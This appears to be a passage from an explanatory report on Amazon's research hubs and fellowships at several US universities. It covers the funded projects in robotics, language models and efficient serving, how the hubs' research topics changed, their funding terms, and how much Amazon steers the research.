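- **Observable correctness.** Does the estimated pose fit both the sensor data and a computer model of the object's shape?
- **Non-degeneracy.** Is there enough data to rule out every substantially different pose?

Both checks are necessary. If a mug's handle is hidden, for example, an estimate can fit everything the camera sees and still put the handle on the wrong side. An estimate that passes both checks is guaranteed to be within a set distance of the true pose.

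The guarantee applies to each estimate separately, so a network that is often wrong can still be useful if the robot looks again whenever a check fails. But the guarantee requires an accurate model of the object's shape, which could be a serious limitation in a warehouse whose products change constantly. It also doesn't cover whether the robot's next movement is safe.

The first check also helps with training. In *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023), several networks estimate poses, a correction step improves the estimates, and the networks train only on those that pass the check. This reduces the need to label images by hand. Passing the first check alone does not give the formal guarantee, so some of these training examples could be wrong.

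### UCLA's health projects and its later interest in trustworthy AI

UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce Inaugural Recipients of Research Gifts and Amazon Fellowships* (2022) reports that the hub chose six projects from 55 proposals and 12 fellows from 25 students in its first round. Each fellow got up to two quarters of funding. One fellow, Antonious Girgis, studied how much accuracy a model loses when it protects privacy.

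Four of the six projects were about health, including predicting depression around childbirth and detecting new viruses. A fifth used AI to simulate wildfires. None of these five has an obvious link to Amazon's business, and they fit the hub's stated aim of working on social problems. In the sixth, Baharan Mirzasoleiman looked for small sets of training examples that train a model nearly as well as the full dataset. The method is also meant to make the model more robust by excluding mislabeled examples.

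Little is public about 2023, though Mangul Lab's *An Amazon Fellow* (2023) names one fellow from that year, Varuni Sarwal. The next known set of projects, which UCLA announced in January 2025, included more work on making AI reliable. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce 2024 Science Hub Awards* (2025) describes eight projects, three of them mainly about trustworthy or safe generative AI.

George Varghese's project is the most closely tied to Amazon. Language models can write the settings that control a computer network, but one serious error can take down a cloud service. Varghese's team planned to have a language model write the settings and to check them with automated reasoning, which uses logic to test whether they meet stated requirements. Amazon was writing these settings by hand. The team also wanted to help test software such as the code behind Route 53, Amazon's service that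 turns website names into network addresses.

Guy Van den Broeck worked on making language models follow rules, such as a ban on toxic language. A language model writes one word at a time, so it is hard to predict whether a sentence it has started will break a rule. Checking every possible ending would take far too long. Van den Broeck uses probabilistic circuits, a type of model whose structure makes such calculations fast. He planned to train a large circuit to imitate a language model, then do the calculations on the circuit instead.

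In the third project, Bolei Zhou looked for ways to control the style, content and safety of AI-generated images by adjusting the model's internal representations. The other five projects included work on drug discovery and sign language translation, and most had little to do with Amazon's business.

### Warehouse robots at Washington

Washington's hub was the most practical of the four, with at least nine of its 16 faculty projects dealing with warehouses, packing or picking up products. Each project received up to $100,000, so the three rounds cost at most $1.6 million.

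The 2022 round, described in UW + Amazon Science Hub's *Amazon and University of Washington announce inaugural Science Hub faculty research awards*, included Jeffrey Lipton's flexible robot wrist. Suction cups in Amazon's warehouses tend to peel off because they are rigidly attached to the arm, and a wrist that can change its stiffness might prevent this. Chiwei Yan studied how many self-driving carts a warehouse needs, since too few cause delays and too many get in each other's way. Karen Leung's project, the only one in that round mainly about safety, aimed to make robots move in ways people can easily predict, so that the robots rarely need an emergency stop.

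Simon Du's project, from the 2023–24 round, was more theoretical. Amazon Science's *Amazon and University of Washington announce new Science Hub fellows* gives only its title, "Theoretically principled representation learning for multi-task reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. It can save effort on many related tasks by first finding a compact description of the world useful for all of them. For example, if 10 features contain everything that matters in 1,000 sensor readings, a simple model for a new task has 10 weights to learn instead of 1,000. This could help a warehouse robot, but the title mentions no Amazon application.

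The 2024–25 projects all involved robots handling objects. UW + Amazon Science Hub (2025) describes one by Abhishek Gupta in which one AI model invents increasingly difficult objects and another learns to pick them up. The aim was a robot that could cope with the huge and changing range of products in Amazon's warehouses. Two other awards went to people with close ties to the partnership. Joshua Smith, the hub's director, shared one for suction cups with built-in sensors, and Siddhartha Srinivasa, the former Amazon robotics director, won one for using language models to correct robots' mistakes. There appears to be no public account of how the hub reviewed its director's proposal.

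Safety was a more common research topic among the nine fellows. Taewan Kim worked on guaranteeing that robots stay safe and stable in uncertain surroundings, and Kazuki Mizuta worked on vehicles that move safely and predictably around people.

The hub also supported research outside these rounds. Maya Cakmak, a member of its advisory board, builds robots that people can teach and that ask for help when they get stuck. Amazon Science's *Maya Cakmak builds teachable robots to help humans* (2023) describes a university lab with a copy of the storage shelves in some Amazon warehouses. Prototype robots there could pick up most products but had difficulty with tightly packed books. A remote operator could make a book easier to grasp by using the robot to slide it partly out from above. The team was also trying to get the robots to learn from this help. The article gives no success rates, so it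 is unclear how much the operators improved the results.

Cakmak's earlier research was for people with disabilities, and included an interface that let Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, control a robot at home with eye movements and a few finger clicks. That work led to a toolkit for building such interfaces, which Amazon's project used in its early tests. Cakmak liked having a practical problem, and said that roboticists otherwise tend to "make up problems that robots can solve".

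## The turn to generative AI and larger fellowships, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 the USC center shifted from federated learning toward generative AI. Amazon was also putting more money into doctoral fellowships, and in October 2025 it launched a $68 million fellowship program at nine universities, including MIT, UCLA and the University of Washington but not USC or Columbia.

### How the USC center's topics changed

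Each yearly call for proposals lists the topics that the center wants to fund.

| Call | Headings, in order |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Web3; learning from human feedback; generative AI and external knowledge; large language models; federated learning; applications and benchmarks for trustworthy machine learning; cryptography and information theory for private learning; fairness, bias and trust; hardware security |
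| March 2024 | Responsible generative AI; large language models; vision and language; search and retrieval; efficient generative AI |
| January 2025 | Foundation model improvements; foundation model evaluation; efficient generative AI; reasoning; knowledge grounding; agentic AI; responsible generative AI; applications of generative AI |

Generative AI was already near the top of the list in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. But the USC-Amazon Center (2023) still asked for work on federated learning, cryptography and fairness. (Web3, the first heading, refers to online services that no single company controls, usually built on blockchains.)

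The list of topics that USC sent to its faculty in March 2024 included none of those three older subjects. It still included privacy, but in narrower forms such as machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Some of the new topics were close to Amazon's retail business, including how to rank search results that contain shoppable images, videos and ads.

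The 2025 list began with better foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Responsible AI was seventh of eight. Under that heading, the USC-Amazon Center (2025) asked for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), protection against prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and agents that stay within set limits.

The order of the headings is only weak evidence about priorities. Applicants could also propose other topics, and work on evaluation or knowledge grounding can make a model more trustworthy too. Still, a professor with a new idea for secure aggregation had an obvious heading to apply under in 2023 but not in 2025. The official mission stayed the same throughout. The USC-Amazon Center's home page, *Engineering Trusted AI*, describes it as fundamental research on privacy, security and trustworthiness in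 machine learning.

### The projects and fellows

| Year | Investigators | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Salman Avestimehr | Continual and federated learning with self- and mixed supervision |
| 2023–24 | Muhao Chen | Robust, controlled text generation |
| 2023–24 | Lars Lindemann, Souti Chattopadhyay | Trustworthy AI code generation |
| 2023–24 | Konstantinos Psounis | Private labeling and learning for voice assistants with cameras |
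| 2024–25 | Robin Jia | Mechanistically-aware decoding for factual answers |
| 2024–25 | Salman Avestimehr | LinearLLM, for running language models faster |
| 2024–25 | Seo Jin Park | Efficient serving of mixture-of-experts models |

The 2023–24 projects were split between the center's earlier interests and generative AI. Amazon Science's *USC + Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning selects six new research projects* describes Psounis's project as a way to keep users' videos private and Avestimehr's as a way to learn from unlabeled data spread across many participants. Two other projects were about AI that writes text or code. In one of them, Lindemann and Chattopadhyay wanted to build a programming assistant that breaks a user's intention into a sequence of suggestions and adapts as the user's trust changes.

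Both of that year's fellows worked on language models. Brihi Joshi studied how to make a model's explanations match human ones. Fei Wang's interests, listed in the USC-Amazon Center's *2023-2024 Amazon ML Fellows*, included protecting models from information leaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training.

By 2024–25, none of the projects was about federated learning, the center's main subject in its first two years. The fellows' work stayed closer to the center's original mission. According to the center's *2024-2025 Amazon ML Fellows*, Zeyu Liu worked on efficient ways to adapt models without losing privacy or safety, Huihan Li on unusual inputs that models handle badly, and Tejas Srinivasan on how people use a model's statements about its own uncertainty.

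### Keeping answers true to their documents

Robin Jia's project is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The model can still make claims that the documents don't support. For example, if a museum's website gives its opening time as 10 o'clock, the model may write 9 because most museums in its training data open at 9.

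At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a decoding method picks one. Jia proposed changing the decoding method. The USC-Amazon Center's *Mechanistically-Aware Decoding for Ensuring Factuality During Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes a method that would use research on the inner workings of language models to steer the text away from claims that the retrieved documents probably don't support. It would need no training for each new task and could be combined with other defenses.

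According to the abstract, the method will substantially reduce unsupported claims, but the abstract gives no numbers, and no paper from the project was found. Even if the method works, an answer faithful to its source document can still be wrong because the document is wrong.

### When people trust an AI too much or too little

The clearest published result from this period is *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), a study of how people's trust in an AI assistant affects whether they take its advice. The paper acknowledges the center's Amazon ML Fellowship.

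Each participant worked through 30 problems. They gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their mind. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. One group answered school science questions, and the other, made up of doctors, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The assistant was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was wrong.

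When doctors had high trust in the assistant, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they had low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the assistant explain why its answer might be right when the user's trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing users to pause made them less likely to accept bad advice, but no more likely to accept good advice.

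The idea also worked with a real language model. The idea's main weakness is that it depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do in everyday use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' behavior instead, but the estimates weren't accurate enough. Each condition also had only 20 doctors.

### Making large models cheaper to run

Avestimehr's LinearLLM project addresses the amount of computation that long texts require. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every other token, so a text of *L* tokens needs about *L*² comparisons, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

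The USC-Amazon Center's *LinearLLM* project has no abstract, but its subtitle matches that of *ATP* (Niu, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2024), a paper from a few months earlier. *ATP* is based on the observation that the tokens in a text overlap a lot in the information they carry. Its method summarizes the text's *L* tokens with a smaller number *r* of "principal keys" and compares each token only with those.

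In the mathematics, each token has a query *q*, which it compares with the keys *K* of all the tokens. The results decide how much weight each token's value, a row of *V*, receives. If *r* directions are enough to describe the text, then *K* = *UK′* and *V* = *UV′*, where *K′* and *V′* have only *r* rows and the columns of *U* are orthonormal. The method also replaces *e*ᶻ with 1 + *z*. Leaving out the scaling steps, this gives

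$$e^{qK^{\top}}V\;\approx\;\left(\mathbf{1}+qK^{\top}\right)V\;=\;\left(\mathbf{1}U+qK'^{\top}\right)V'$$

The last expression needs only *r* comparisons per token. With 128 principal keys, a text of 4,000 tokens needs 512,000 comparisons instead of 16 million. The replacement for *e*ᶻ is accurate only when *z* is close to 0 (at *z* = 2 it gives 3 instead of 7.4). But the researchers trained each model a little more after the change, which can make up for some of the error.

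Using fewer keys lowered accuracy only a little. On a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 model scored 79.5% with ordinary attention, 79.1% with half as many keys as tokens, and 76.3% with a quarter as many.

These results are a little less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, using a quarter of the keys cuts the comparisons to a quarter, but the work still grows with the square of the input length. Niu and colleagues measured near-linear running time in a separate test, with the number of keys fixed at 128. Second, the Llama tests used only the first token of each answer, so they don't measure how well the method works for generating long texts. The paper came out in March 2024, before USC chose the project, so it can't be a result of the grant.

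Park's project is about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized parts, called experts, and send each token to only one or two of them. Such a model can therefore be very large without doing much more computation per token. The experts usually sit on different graphics processors (GPUs), and some receive many more tokens than others. Suppose four GPUs have one expert each, and 80 tokens arrive, with 50 going to one expert and 10 to each of the others. In an ordinary system all four must finish before any token moves on, so the other three GPUs are idle about 80% of the time.

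The USC-Amazon Center's *Hardware-Efficient Serving by Layer-wise Adaptive Batching* proposes letting tokens queue separately at each layer of the model. Park and coauthors built a system of this kind the following year. *Toward Cost-Efficient Serving of Mixture-of-Experts with Asynchrony* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a free GPU starts on whichever layer has enough tokens waiting. Experts that receive many tokens run often, and the others run once they have a batch worth processing.

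On eight GPUs, with one expert per token, the system produced 2.0 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as SGLang, a leading system for running language models. On 16 GPUs it produced about three times as many, because SGLang got no faster with the extra hardware. Its drawback is a longer wait between tokens when there are few users.

The test setup somewhat favored the new system. Wang and colleagues used short texts, modified the model to need less memory, and replaced the part that chooses experts with random choices that followed a measured pattern. The gain was smaller with two experts per token. The work closely matches the project's abstract, but it is unconfirmed whether the center paid for it.

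### How this fits a center for trustworthy AI

In *USC+Amazon Center Announces 2024-2025 Projects and Fellows* (Soetirto, 2024), Avestimehr described the three 2024–25 projects as "all aimed at advancing foundational research in trustworthy AI". Daniel Marcu, the Amazon liaison, said they built on the center's strengths in responsible AI and addressed questions "from methods for reducing hallucinations to improving inference efficiency".

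This is easy to accept for Jia's project, since a model that invents claims can't be trusted, but harder for the other two. Park's abstract is entirely about using GPUs well, with nothing on privacy, security or trust. Neither project is presented as a way to protect privacy, though one could argue that cheaper models are easier to run on a user's own device, where the data can stay private. Niu and colleagues warn that cheaper serving also helps people who want to run harmful services.

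The change is better explained by Amazon's needs. The center's home page lists Marcu as a vice president at Alexa, but by late 2024 Marcu was Amazon's vice president of artificial general intelligence, in the group that builds its large models. Such a group has an obvious interest in lower running costs.

### The terms at USC and Illinois

USC's 2024 call for proposals offered about $75,000 per project for one year, with a possible second year. The money was a gift without overhead. The center expected to choose about four projects but announced three, so the cohort probably cost Amazon about $225,000, not counting fellowships.

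Winners had to submit quarterly reports and a final report and present their work at two events. Columbia's gift rules, by comparison, don't let a donor require technical reports.

Applicants could also send a one-page abstract before the full proposal. Amazon would comment on whether it wanted to collaborate, whether the work might have new uses and whether it matched "industry goals". The call described this feedback as a way to make proposals more relevant.

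Avestimehr, the center's director and an Amazon Scholar, had projects selected in both 2023–24 and 2024–25. A committee of USC professors and Amazon researchers judged the 2024 proposals. The call for proposals has no rule for applicants who help run the center, so it is not publicly clear how the committee handled his proposal.

Amazon's AICE Center at the University of Illinois does bar board members who have applied from taking part in the review, according to its *Call for Proposals 2025-2026*. The call lists the same eight topics as USC's, in the same order, which suggests that Amazon wrote the list. Illinois also planned one or two larger projects, limited to foundation model improvements, reasoning, agents and applications, so responsible AI was not eligible for the extra money.

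The Illinois terms protect Amazon if it later builds something similar to a professor's proposal. Proposals can't contain confidential information, and Amazon may pursue "competitive, similar, or identical ideas" without paying the applicant. Companies often ask for such terms because their own staff may already be working on the same idea. But this is awkward for professors, because a proposal needs enough detail to win and Amazon may use any of that detail.

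Parts of the Illinois text refer to "the USC Center", so someone may have copied them from a USC document. That doesn't prove USC had the same terms, and USC's 2025 submission instructions are open only to people with a USC account.

### How much Amazon steers the research

Amazon has a lot of influence over which questions researchers study, but nothing in these calls gives it control over their results.

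The projects changed along with the topics, but most of the field turned to language models in the same years, and many USC professors would have done so without Amazon's encouragement. Avestimehr's paper on attention, for example, was public before the center funded the project, so the money seems to have supported a direction he had already chosen.

Company money can also support work that commercial competition neglects. Srinivasan said that the race to build the best language model can "sideline human-centric approaches", and was glad that Amazon valued research on users. Measuring how much the hubs change what professors study would require comparing the winners with similar applicants who lost, but the universities don't publish the losing proposals.

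### The $68 million fellowship program

The AI PhD Fellowship, which Amazon announced in October 2025, is much larger than any of the hubs. It supports more than 100 doctoral students for two years. Amazon Science's *Amazon launches $68 million AI PhD Fellowship program* breaks the money down as follows:

| | Per year | Over two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student funding | $10 million | $20 million | 29% |
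| AWS credits | $24 million | $48 million | 71% |

Students who train large models need a lot of computing, so the AWS credits are valuable to them. But the credits probably cost Amazon less than their face value, and they get future researchers used to working on Amazon's systems. Cash makes up less than a third of the program's announced total.

The nine universities are Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, UCLA, Illinois, UT Austin and Washington. Each receives $1.1 million a year for tuition, fees and stipends. The University of Washington will get $2.2 million over two years, more than the $1.9 million Amazon initially put into the university's hub. Amazon has not publicly explained why USC and Columbia are not on the list.

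The fellows were chosen by their universities, but Amazon asked the universities to favor work with a large effect on practical AI problems. The main subjects are agents, generative models, efficient computing systems and automated reasoning, which Amazon hopes will keep a model's output accurate and within policy. Safety is a minor theme at MIT, where the hub awarded the fellowships. Of the nine students in *Nine MIT PhD students named Amazon AI Fellows* (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2025), only Songyuan Zhang, who works on teams of robots and other agents, has safety as a main subject.

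UCLA shows how quickly the fellowships have grown. UCLA Samueli (2026) counted 42 Amazon-funded doctoral students in the winter quarter of 2026:

- **Amazon Fellows (13):** two quarters of support and an internship opportunity, for work on subjects including imaging and sensing, security and privacy, and robotics.
- **Amazon AI PhD Fellows (15):** two years of support under the national program.
- **Amazon Trainium Fellows (14):** three quarters of support and an internship, for work on deep learning with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

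Together these came to nearly $1 million, about as much as the UCLA hub's first-year budget. The Trainium fellowships, which also run at five other universities, benefit Amazon most directly. A new chip needs software and people who know how to use it, and these students help provide both.

### Where the five hubs stood in 2026

| Hub | Latest confirmed activity |
|---|---|
| Columbia | Symposium in April 2025, near the end of Amazon's original five-year commitment |
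| USC | Call for 2025–26 projects, issued in January 2025 |
| MIT | Nine AI PhD Fellows, October 2025 |
| UCLA | 42 fellows in the winter quarter, reported in April 2026 |
| Washington | Nine students chosen for the AI PhD Fellowship, October 2025 |

UCLA's hub was active in 2026. Amazon's wider program was too, since the Amazon-Virginia Tech Initiative accepted proposals for projects starting in fall 2026.

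It is less clear whether the USC center is still active. Its website, including its *Newsroom*, links to the 2025–26 call but lists no projects or fellows after 2024–25, and no public record of a later cohort was found. The center may have closed, paused or stopped updating its site. It announced the 2024–25 projects in December 2024, four months after they were due to start, but a similar delay would not explain the missing listings, because any projects from the 2025 call would have been over a year old by late 2026.
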